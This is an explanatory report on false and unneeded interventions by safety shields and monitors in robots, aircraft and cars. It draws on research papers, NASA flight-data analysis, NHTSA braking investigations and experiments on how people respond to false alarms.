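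*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes filters for groups of machines that cannot see each other's commands. Each filter assumes that the other machines will do the worst thing they can. In return, a machine that finds an acceptable command keeps the whole group within the safety condition, whatever the others do. The paper says this assumption may look overly conservative but should matter mainly close to unsafe states. That is a weaker defence for machines that normally work close to those states, as cars do in dense traffic. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a filter changed a remote operator's commands in 8 per cent of control cycles in one set-up and 27 per cent in another, though the set-ups differed in several ways, including how long the robot spent near the safety boundary.

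Acting early can make each intervention gentler. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compares two filters on a robot arm that a learned controller moves near a fixed obstacle. A filter that looked ahead began correcting 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while one that reacted only to distance began about 0.1 seconds before. Neither let the arm collide, and the early filter's commands were smoother. But a pedestrian, unlike a fixed obstacle, might step back, so acting two seconds earlier would also interrupt more approaches that would have ended safely.

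### Errors in the model

Assuming that the car can brake at only 5 m/s² when it can brake at 8 m/s² underestimates the tyres' friction coefficient, or grip, by about 0.3. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tests the effect of such errors on a vehicle that has to stay inside a corridor. The team varied the true grip and the filter's assumed grip independently from 0.52 to 1.32, and ran 30 trials for each of 81 combinations. The filter's intervention rate fell from 92 per cent at the lowest assumed grip to 60 per cent at the highest.

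Underestimating grip did not make the vehicle safer. With a true grip of 0.92, the vehicle left the corridor in 40 per cent of trials when the filter assumed 0.20 too little, and in 43 per cent when it assumed 0.20 too much. When the error was 0.30 in either direction, about 90 per cent of trials failed. If a shield underestimates grip, a car braking in a straight line merely stops early, but overcautious commands can cause a failure in a vehicle that also has to steer.

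A shield can also block safe actions when its model is learned from too little data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each probability in the model and builds the shield for the worst values in those ranges. With few observations, the ranges are wide. If an action has caused no harm in 20 trials, the paper's 95 per cent interval still includes harm probabilities of up to 17 per cent, so a shield with a 5 per cent threshold blocks the action. After 100 harmless trials, the upper limit falls to 3.6 per cent and the shield allows the action.

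In simulations that included a version of the game Pacman, very small samples were sometimes not enough to build a shield that met the safety limit. As the samples grew, the controllers' rewards came close to those under a fully known model. Shields built from single best estimates often led to higher rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

### Errors in perception

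Repeated checks make it more likely that a random sensor error will trigger a needless takeover. Suppose a car follows another at a steady 32 m, the switch requires at least 29 m, and the distance readings have a standard deviation of 1 m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a reading falls below 29 m about once in 740 checks. At ten checks a second, the chance of at least one needless takeover within ten seconds is about 13 per cent.

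A safety margin makes unnecessary takeovers more frequent. Adding 3 m for ranging error raises the threshold to 32 m, and half of all readings then trigger a takeover. Averaging the last ten readings cuts the error to about 0.3 m, but the average describes where the car was almost half a second ago. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s covers 9 m in that time.

Larger margins don't help when the system misidentifies something. If the camera software reports the shadow of a bridge as a stationary vehicle, the shield correctly applies its rule to a vehicle that isn't there, even though the measured distance may be accurate to the centimetre.

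### Weak backups and coarse models

A shield has to take over while its backup controller can still keep the machine safe, even if the machine is capable of more than the backup will do. Consider a shuttle bus with standing passengers, whose backup never brakes harder than 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shield has to take over 71 m from an obstacle, although the bus's brakes could stop it from 29 m. The shield therefore overrides a controller that planned to brake later and harder, even if that controller would have stopped in time.

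The backup's next action determines how much a needless takeover disrupts the task. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares responses for a robot whose payload must not come too close to a pair of battery terminals. With the same trigger and margin, the robot succeeded at its task substantially more often when the backup retreated than when it held still. Filters that made the smallest possible correction left considerably more hazard without measurably improving task success, because the payload could stay near the boundary. The smallest correction is therefore not always the least disruptive over a whole task.

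Coarse models also make shields keep larger safety margins. The deletion procedure in the braking example recorded distance in steps of 1 m and allowed a car at 20 m/s to come within 25 m. If the model divides distance into wider cells, the shield must assume that the car is at the nearest point of its cell, and it must repeat this rounding in each of the five half-second steps the car needs to stop. The shortest permitted distance rises to 30 m with 2 m cells, 35 m with 5 m cells, and 50 m with 10 m cells, which is twice the true figure. Designers are tempted to use the coarsest model because it needs only a tenth as many states as the original.

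Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out a further problem that no choice of margin solves. Two real situations may look identical in the model, and a controller may be safe because it treats them differently. A shield that uses only the model may then be unable to certify that controller.

### Learned monitors in unfamiliar conditions

A learned monitor may react to a harmless change in conditions. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a trained function that estimates how close a system is to danger. The function is valid only if its value doesn't rise on average while the system runs, so the paper's monitor checks for a sustained rise.

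In one simulation, researchers disturbed the system partway through each run, which made the learned function invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs, yet the system never left its safe set, even when nothing intervened. The alarms were correct under the monitor's rule, because the function no longer matched the system, but all of them were false as warnings of harm. They disappeared after the researchers retrained the function for the new conditions.

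They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands, into 180 runs. With no protective stop, the monitor raised an alarm in 137 runs, but the arm left its permitted workspace in only 83. At least 54 of the alarms, or 39 per cent, therefore came in runs where the arm stayed inside. These count as false alarms only if the hazard is defined as leaving the workspace rather than as the fault itself.

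Filters that judge the meaning of a movement have a similar difficulty. *CSF* (2026) describes one for neural networks that generate body movements. Across four such networks, 88 to 100 per cent of harmless movements either passed through essentially unchanged or moved towards the intended safe version, so the filter altered up to 12 per cent in some other way. The filter was given a list of the people and objects in the scene, and one that had to recognise them itself would presumably make more mistakes.

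### When a limit on risk forces a shield to block safe controllers

Perfect models and sensors would still not eliminate every unneeded intervention if the shield has to keep the probability of harm below a limit *ν*. Heck and colleagues restate the two classical guarantees for such a limit, in terms of policies, the rules by which controllers choose their actions:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the controller follows, the shielded system reaches a bad state with probability at most *ν*.
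- **Strong permissiveness**, or minimal interference: if a policy already meets that limit by itself, the shield never changes its choices.

When the threshold *ν* is zero, a classical shield is both strongly safe and strongly permissive. But for every threshold with 0 < *ν* < 1, there is provably a Markov decision process with five states and no cycles for which no shield is both.

The proof uses a small example with *ν* = 0.5. From the start, chance sends the machine left or right with equal probability. On either side, the controller can act carefully, which always ends well, or recklessly, which always ends in the bad state. The five states are the start, the left side, the right side, the good ending and the bad ending. There are four policies that don't involve randomising:

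| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| B | Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

The shield must allow recklessness on the left to avoid blocking B, and on the right to avoid blocking C. But if it allows both, it never blocks D, which always causes harm. It therefore has to forbid recklessness on at least one side, which blocks B or C even though both were safe. When the machine goes left, the shield can't distinguish B from D because it never observes what the controller would have done on the right.

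A limit of 50 per cent would be absurd in practice, but the argument also works for a limit of 5 per cent. Suppose the machine reaches this fork in only one run out of ten, and all other runs are harmless. The same four policies then have harm probabilities of 0, 5, 5 and 10 per cent, and the same conflict arises.

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any other policy would break the limit, and they prove that such shields always exist. In the example, one saturated shield allows recklessness only on the left and another only on the right, so the designer has to choose between them.

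Shields can differ greatly in how often they intervene. In a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a controller that pursued only its reward had a 12.5 per cent probability of reaching the pit, well within the limit of 20 per cent. The classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk, allowed only 2 per cent of the controller's choices. A shield built from the controller's logged behaviour allowed 97 per cent and still guaranteed that the risk stayed within the limit. Training a controller to prefer safe choices did not always reduce the classical shield's interventions. The shield allowed 99 per cent of such a controller's choices in the larger of two drone simulations, but only 55 per cent in the smaller one, where the controller alone had a 1.4 per cent probability of reaching a bad state. In the corridor, it again allowed only 2 per cent.

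Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits only safe policies and, under some conditions, every safe policy. This is consistent with the theorem because their shield receives more information. With each action, the controller also outputs how much risk it will take in each possible next state. Policy B would output a risk of 100 per cent on the left and zero on the right, which averages 50 per cent. The shield can then allow recklessness on the left and forbid it on the right. This requires a controller designed to output these risks, unlike an existing neural network that outputs only steering commands.

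### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Suppose a machine meets one real hazard in 1,000 hours and its monitor detects 99 per cent of hazards. The monitor checks once a second, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. In 1,000 hours it makes 3.6 million checks, which produce an average of 36 false alarms and 0.99 true ones, so only 2.7 per cent of alarms are true. Someone who uses the machine for an hour a day gets a false alarm about once a month and a true alarm about once every three years.

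For half of the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall to 0.99 per 1,000 hours, the same rate as true alarms. That requires a false-alarm probability of 0.99 ÷ 3,600,000 per check, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Better detection alone would hardly help, since even a monitor that caught every hazard would raise 36 false alarms for each true one.

The same monitor can look excellent in testing because hazards are more frequent there. If engineers stage one hazard an hour, it raises 0.99 true alarms and 0.036 false ones per hour, so 96 per cent of its alarms are true.

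Successive checks cover almost the same scene, so a shadow that causes one false reading will probably cause another a second later. The figures above count each of these readings as a separate alarm, as if the checks were independent. The correlation doesn't change the average of 36 false readings per 1,000 hours. But if they come in runs of ten on average, the operator experiences only 3.6 false alarms in that time, and 22 per cent of alarms are true. With runs of that length, half of the alarms would be true at a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 360,000 per check.

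Dependence between checks also makes it less effective to wait for two positive readings in a row. If the checks were independent, waiting would reduce false alarms to about one in 2.8 million hours. But if each false reading has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, false readings come in runs of ten on average, and waiting eliminates only one false alarm in ten. It also delays the intervention by a second, during which the car in the braking example travels 20 m.

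False alarms may also cluster by place. If a particular bridge causes them, a driver who passes it every day gets many, while most drivers get none. A fleet-wide average doesn't show this difference.

Some monitors limit false alarms without assuming independence. The one that Cao, Wu and colleagues designed starts each run with an evidence score of 1, raises the score when the danger estimate rises unexpectedly, and gives an alarm at 20. If the learned function is valid, the chance of reaching 20 during a run is at most 5 per cent, however many checks the run contains. Because the score resets with each run, a robot that completes 20 runs a day could still average one false alarm a day. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs to 5 per cent would mean raising the alarm level to 20,000, and the monitor would then take longer to detect a real problem.

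### Moving the threshold

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the monitor then misses more hazards. Suppose the monitor in the base-rate example calculates a danger score. Harmless checks have an average score of 0 and hazards have an average of 6.6, both with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm threshold of 4.26 reproduces the figures above. The table shows the effects of moving the threshold and of using a better sensor, which widens the gap between harmless and hazardous scores.

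| Gap between averages | Threshold | Hazards missed | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 3.50 | 0.1% | about 830 | 0.1% |
| 6.6 | 4.26 | 1% | 36 | 3% |
| 6.6 | 5.01 | 6% | 1 | 49% |
| 7.3 | 5.01 | 1% | 1 | 50% |

Raising the threshold makes about half of the alarms true, but the monitor then misses almost six times as many hazards. Widening the gap by 11 per cent gives the same improvement without any more misses. The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution even at extremes that occur once in millions of checks. Real sensors often have more extreme errors than that, so the actual trade-off is likely to be worse.

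Cao, Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards by varying how much evidence their monitor required early in a run. They counted false alarms in a simulated system whose learned function was valid, and missed hazards on a faulty robot arm that stopped at each alarm.

| Evidence required early on | False alarms in the simulation, from the worst starting state | Robot runs that left the workspace |
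|---|---|---|
| Little | 3.5% | 11% |
| Standard | 0.9% | 22% |
| Much | 0.1% | 36% |
| No monitor | None | 46% |

The two columns come from different systems, so they can't be used to work out how many extra false alarms it takes to avoid one missed hazard, but both change in the expected direction. Even the most sensitive setting missed some failures. Under certain faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

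Better information can reduce both kinds of error. A car that measures its grip could use the 5 m/s² assumption only on wet roads. With the 3 m ranging allowance, its switch would act at 47 m on wet roads and 32 m on dry ones, so it would prevent the wet crash without the extra takeovers on dry roads. In the corridor experiments, a filter given the correct grip completed all 30 trials at every grip level. A faster brake, a stronger backup or a finer model also lets the shield wait longer without reducing safety.

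Adding another test is less clearly an improvement. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a safety gate that approves a robot's motion only if the path is free of obstacles and stays within a safe corridor. At the top of a staircase, the obstacle test passed in all 361 cycles, and only the corridor test kept the robot from driving down the stairs. In a scenario with a clear path, the same gate refused motion in 44 per cent of cycles. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but any test that can block motion by itself adds its own false alarms. If two tests each detect 99 per cent of hazards and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree before the shield acts makes false alarms far rarer but lowers detection to 98 per cent.

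## How often do shields intervene wrongly?

No single figure shows how often shields intervene wrongly, because researchers and regulators divide their counts by different things and many never judge whether an intervention was needed. One of the most detailed measurements comes from light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tulsa fed recordings of real flights into NASA's ground-collision avoidance software and counted how often it would have taken control. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored their study, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*.

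### One count, several rates

The software would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours of flight, which the team had divided into 8,241 segments. That count produces very different rates:

| Unit | Rate |
|---|---|
| Per second of flight | 0.06%, or one activation in 1,800 seconds |
| Per hour | 2.0 activations |
| Per segment, on average | 0.8 activations |
| Segments with at least one activation | 34% |
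| Activations that were unneeded | Unknown |

Both figures are correct, but the software looks almost silent when measured per second, while the share of segments suggests that it would disturb one flight in three. A pilot deciding whether to keep the system on probably cares more about the hourly rate or the share of flights than the per-second figure.

Papers on learned controllers often report the share of time steps in which the shield changed a command. That figure combines how often the shield intervenes with how long each intervention lasts. In a 60-second run, a filter that makes one gentle six-second correction has an intervention rate of 10 per cent. A switch that brakes hard three times, for half a second each, has a rate of 2.5 per cent, though most passengers would find the braking worse.

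The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because somebody has to judge each activation.

### NASA's software on real flights

The software continually simulates three escape manoeuvres (a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn), whereas Auto GCAS on the F-16 relies on a single wings-level climb. The software takes over only when the last workable manoeuvre is about to bring the aircraft too close to the terrain. In the tested version, the minimum clearance was 50 feet.

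The flights were by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County, from January to April 2021. Hook and colleagues took the flight data from ADS-B, the radio signals in which aircraft broadcast their position, altitude and speed about once a second. These signals don't include the bank angle and some other values that the software needs, so the team calculated them from the flight path. They started a new segment wherever the signal had a gap of more than 30 seconds, and segments lasted 25 minutes on average. Because one flight could produce several segments, the share of whole flights affected is probably higher than 34 per cent.

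The activations were very unevenly spread. The last column below is calculated from the published figures:

| Activations in the segment | Share of all segments | Share of affected segments | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1% | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 8.4% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 12.5% | 43.5% |

Hook and colleagues label the figures in the third column "percentage of activations", but they are percentages of affected segments. Segments with a single activation make up more than half of affected segments but account for less than a quarter of all activations. About 4 per cent of segments produced over 40 per cent of the activations, with roughly eight each.

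Many of these were training flights. Student pilots practise touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway, takes off again and circles back. The software does not activate inside a rectangle drawn around each recorded runway, but most of the remaining activations occurred just outside these rectangles, as the aircraft came in low. A pilot who repeated the circuit could trigger the software again at the same point. GPS errors also made some aircraft appear to be beside the runway when they were on it.

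The rectangles still cut the number of activations by nearly half in the March data, from 3,482 to 1,819, or from 3.7 an hour to 2.0. The share of segments affected fell from 60 to 34 per cent. These data covered 2,318 segments and about 930 hours. Hook and colleagues suggest silencing the software anywhere within a set distance of an airstrip, which should remove more activations but would also leave the aircraft unprotected over a larger area.

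### How many of those activations were unneeded?

Hook and colleagues' summary describes all the affected segments as having "unrequired" activations, but their detailed analysis is more cautious. On one training flight, the pilot practised emergency landings away from any recorded runway, and the team judged several of the activations to be warranted. The ground was close, so a pull-up would have been at worst a nuisance intervention, not a false alarm. In another segment, the recorded altitude twice dropped to almost zero within seconds because of a data error. Such errors affected less than 1 per cent of the runs.

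The team did not count how many activations were warranted, so 34 per cent is not a false-alarm rate. Still, most of the activations must have been unneeded, because if even half were justified, then about once an hour these Cessnas would have come within moments of hitting the ground.

Replaying old flights is useful because the shield never acted in them, so the recordings show what the pilots did on their own. After the shield's first activation in a replay, however, the recording is no longer realistic, because a real pull-up would have changed the rest of the flight. The share of segments with at least one activation is therefore more reliable than the total number of activations.

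The calculated values add some uncertainty too, because the team had no wind data and had to smooth a noisy estimate of the bank angle. The results cover only one type of aircraft, one area full of training flights and one version of the software. No pilot felt any of these activations, so the study can't show how many pilots would have tolerated them.

The same software did very well at preventing simulated crashes. An autopilot flew a virtual Cessna 172 from 64,493 random starting points over southern California, often straight towards the ground. The software activated in 49,804 trials, and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of those, a protection rate of 98.45 per cent. The team excluded starting points where the software would already have been calling for a recovery, and discarded the only crash without an activation because that aircraft had started too close to the terrain. A second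 autopilot flew every recovery, so the result doesn't cover a pilot who resists the recovery.

Most simulated activations happened with a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the ground, which suggests that the software could often wait longer and spare pilots some nuisance activations. But many of the failures involved low speed and mountainous terrain, where waiting would make a crash more likely. The Air Force Institute of Technology's repository lists a conference paper with the same title as the protection study, *Evaluating a Ground Collision Avoidance System Using Simulation Based Techniques*, as withdrawn, without giving a reason.

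### Intervention rates around learned controllers

Researchers have reported many intervention rates for learned controllers, but most include every intervention, whether or not it was needed. For example, the rates of 8 and 27 per cent of control cycles for the remotely operated humanoid robot are calculated this way.

A much higher rate comes from robots that people control with brain signals. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) used recordings of 5,184 trials in which nine people imagined movements. A trained decoder guessed which of four movements the person was imagining and turned the guess into a robot command such as "grasp" or "rotate". The monitor halted the command if the decoder was too uncertain, the signal looked contaminated, the guesses kept changing, or the planned action broke a logical rule.

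The monitor halted 52 to 71 per cent of trials, depending on the decoder. The decoders were right in only 27 to 46 per cent of trials, so most commands should have been halted. Kim and Parker Jones also report a "safety rate" of 94 to 97 per cent, which is the share of trials in which the monitor either halted a wrong command or allowed a right one.

These figures make it possible to work out the needless halts. Let *F* be the share of all trials in which the monitor halted a correct command, and *M* the share in which it allowed a wrong one. The best decoder was wrong in 54 per cent of trials, and its monitor halted 52.3 per cent of trials and decided correctly in 94.2 per cent. So

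*F* + *M* = 5.8%

54% − *M* + *F* = 52.3%

which gives an *F* of about 2 per cent and an *M* of about 4 per cent. In a separate test, Kim and Parker Jones used only a threshold on the decoder's confidence. If the decoder was equally accurate in that test, the same calculation gives a very different result:

| Monitor | Trials halted | Correct decisions | Needless halts, as a share of all trials | Needless halts, as a share of all halts |
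|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 52% | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Confidence threshold only | 68% | 57% | 29% | 42% |

The simpler monitor halted about a third more trials but made roughly 14 times as many needless halts. The total intervention rate is therefore a poor guide to how many interventions are wrong.

Even the full monitor's results may not apply in other settings. In a simulated noise test, its decisions were correct in only 36.5 per cent of cases when the signal was clean and in 98.1 per cent when it was noisy. A monitor that halted everything would also have a high safety rate on very noisy signals, because nearly every command would be wrong, but the robot would be useless to the person controlling it. Kim and Parker Jones warn that high intervention rates may harm task fluency and user satisfaction.

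In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026), a neural network controller steered a simulated vehicle past ten round obstacles to a goal, while a barrier filter served as the shield and corrected its commands. The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the controller proposes a command outside the shield's safe set. It covers all interventions, including the filter's early corrections.

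Stolz and colleagues then changed the vehicle's brakes, engine power and mass. When they weakened the brakes and updated the shield to match, it intervened more often, as it should with a longer stopping distance. When they left the shield's old assumptions in place, the vehicle hit obstacles. A falling intervention rate could mean that the controller has improved or that the shield's braking assumptions are wrong. The shield also intervened more often with a lighter vehicle or a stronger engine, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often or more often.

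Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, deal with drift, a change over time in the data that a trained model receives. Their system manages image classifiers rather than a physical machine, so it is only indirect evidence about shields. It checks a small random sample of the classifier's recent answers and calculates an upper bound on the error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + allowance for sampling error

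If the bound exceeds a set limit, the classifier stops answering or hands its cases to someone else, and the system may then retrain it or restore an earlier version. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, the sample contains 5 per cent errors and the allowance is 6 points. Adding the two gives a bound of 11 per cent, so the classifier stops, although its true error rate is probably acceptable. Checking more answers would shrink the allowance and prevent some of these stops, but labelling them costs money.

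Lamaakal and colleagues assign a penalty to every intervention and report near-zero safety violations at a moderate total penalty. That total includes both needed and unneeded interventions. Their mathematical guarantee limits the chance of missing a dangerous rise in errors, but not the chance of a needless stop.

Repeated encounters with the same obstacle can also inflate the number of interventions. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shield may have to intervene repeatedly around a fixed obstacle, for example in a mine where vehicles keep driving the same routes. If a vehicle passes the obstacle 50 times, a log may show 50 interventions with a single cause, much like the repeated activations on the Cessnas' training circuits. Lv, Wang and colleagues propose repairing the safety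 proof, and if necessary the controller, around that obstacle.

### Unneeded braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking is a shield around a human driver, and it is common enough to have generated thousands of complaints, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates. NHTSA (2023) described the alleged fault to Volkswagen as braking "with no imminent collision hazard present", which is a false alarm in the strict sense. NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which is more thorough and may lead to a recall.

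NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that Volkswagen said some customers who bought the Atlas, a large SUV, may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or told them the braking was normal. If these were nuisance interventions, the owners and the dealers may both have been right.

False braking has had more serious consequences in heavy trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler, with 24 reports of crashes, 13 of injuries and one involving a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by five miles an hour. The trucks that had a braking system called OnGuard instead of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance drew significantly fewer claims. They were the same models and years as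 the others, so the braking system is a likely reason for the difference.

Insurance Journal (2024) reported 46 complaints about Honda's Insight and Passport when NHTSA opened its investigation. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*.

The largest count concerns Tesla's "phantom braking", in which the controller itself, not a shield, braked for no visible reason. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) attributes it to the cars' cruise control and driver-assistance functions, and separates it from emergency braking. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this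 did not rule out a defect.

| Vehicles investigated | Number of vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Unique reports from all sources | Reports of crashes or fires | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action by the manufacturer |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700, 2017–22 | About 250,000 | 32 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |
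| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 44 | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–22 (at opening, March 2024) | 250,712 | 46 | Not given | 3 | Later upgraded to engineering analysis |

The number of reports depends heavily on who collects them. FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* reported 18 complaints when the truck case opened, and the total reached 347 after Daimler supplied its own records. In the Tesla case, complaints to NHTSA made up less than 5 per cent of the unique reports. The Honda figure dates from before the manufacturer supplied its records, so it may look low for this reason alone.

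Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around a recall, the opening of its own investigation and news coverage. They later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A software change Tesla made in early 2022 may explain part of the decline, but some owners may have stopped complaining.

There were about 37 reports per 1,000 Teslas, 1.9 per 1,000 Atlases and 1.4 per 1,000 trucks. These are not false-alarm rates, because a driver may file only one report about unneeded braking that happens every week, or none about braking that happens once. Comparisons within one manufacturer are more reliable because its customers complain through the same channels. NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest report rate among comparable Volkswagens, while its closing summary of the preliminary evaluation put the 2018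 Atlas's rate close to those of the comparable models.

NHTSA's summaries of the Tesla, Daimler and Volkswagen cases give no rate per mile. If each 2019 Atlas had covered 50,000 miles, the 187 reports would amount to one per 27 million miles. If drivers reported only one event in 100, the true rate would be one per 270,000 miles. Nobody knows what share of events drivers report, so complaint data can show that a problem exists but not how often it happens.

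### What a useful report would contain

A manufacturer or research team could make its false-alarm figures far more informative by publishing a few basic facts together:

- the hours, distance and number of trips, broken down by conditions such as runway approaches and cruising flight
- the number of separate interventions, how long they lasted, and when two count as one
- who judged whether each was needed, from what evidence and by what definition
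- how the interventions were spread across operators, vehicles and places
- the number of missed hazards at the same settings, since a shield that never acts has no false alarms
- the software version and the thresholds in use.

Judging a small random sample of activations can be enough to estimate the share that were warranted. Suppose Hook and colleagues had picked 200 of their 6,757 activations at random and found that ten were warranted. The estimated share would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 per cent. Activations from the same flight tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty would be somewhat larger, but even this rough estimate would fill the gap in their results.

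A report of no false alarms also needs to state how many hours the shield ran. If a shield runs for *n* hours without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about 3/*n* per hour. Having no false alarms in 3,377 hours would still be compatible with a rate of about one every 1,100 hours, and having none in ten hours of demonstrations would be compatible with about one every three hours.

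## How do people respond to false alarms in experiments?

The usual explanation for why people disable alarms is that false alarms lower their trust, so they respond late, ignore some alarms or stop using the system altogether. Experiments support parts of this explanation under some conditions, but most measure how quickly or how often people respond to a warning, not whether they would switch it off.

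### From false alarms to disuse

Each false alarm makes the next alarm less credible, so people may fail to respond when the danger is real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and usually trace it to *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used the word "disuse" for ignoring, underusing or switching off automation that would have helped. They contrasted it with "misuse", relying on automation too much.

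Lee and See argued in a 2004 review that people's trust should match what a system can do. Too little trust leads to disuse and too much leads to misuse. Someone who stops trusting a warning that is nearly always wrong, and ignores it, may therefore have judged it correctly.

People can trust an alarm's sound and its silence to different degrees. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. A driver complies by braking at a collision warning, and relies on the system by glancing at a map because no warning has sounded. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make the sound less informative, while missed hazards should reduce only reliance, because they make the silence less reassuring.

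Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, examined whether compliance (responding to alarms) and reliance (trusting the monitor when it is silent) are independent. In their work, missed hazards reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. If that holds more widely, false alarms make users respond less readily to alarms and go back to watching for the hazard themselves.

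### Answering some alarms and not others

People rarely stop responding to alarms altogether. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10 per cent or so responded to either all of the alarms or none.

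Matching, or answering alarms at the same rate as they turn out to be true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 60 per cent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 60 per cent of the time. A person who answers 60 per cent of them at random is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and ignores 40 per cent of the real hazards.

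Ignoring alarms saves attention for other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task similar to flying and a display that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved. Whether they were better off overall depends on how many real conflicts they would have missed.

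Experiments with simulated drones also gave participants too much to do, which makes each unneeded alert more disruptive than it would be for someone with time to spare. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had people fly a drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems all at once. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared four groups. One monitored the drone's systems without automated help, one had a perfectly reliable aid, and two had aids that were 60 per cent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with separate effects on compliance and reliance.

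### Two recent driving experiments

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers real dashcam videos lasting one to five seconds. In the first experiment, 46 drivers indicated whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every video contained a hazard, and a series of beeps announced most of the hazards. Drivers responded about 0.4 seconds faster when the beeps started half a second before the hazard than when there were no beeps. The beeps also helped when they came slightly late, and when the system missed one hazard in five.

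The second experiment added false alarms. Only half of the videos contained a hazard, and each of 48 new drivers heard 100 warnings, of which 20 were false for one group and 50 for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the warnings than without. A statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

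Even a warning that was right four times out of five gave no benefit. But the experiments differed in more than false alarms. Hazards were also half as common, and drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard before locating it. They were watching closely and located about 93 per cent of the hazards, so a warning could add little. A tired or distracted driver might have gained more from the same beeps.

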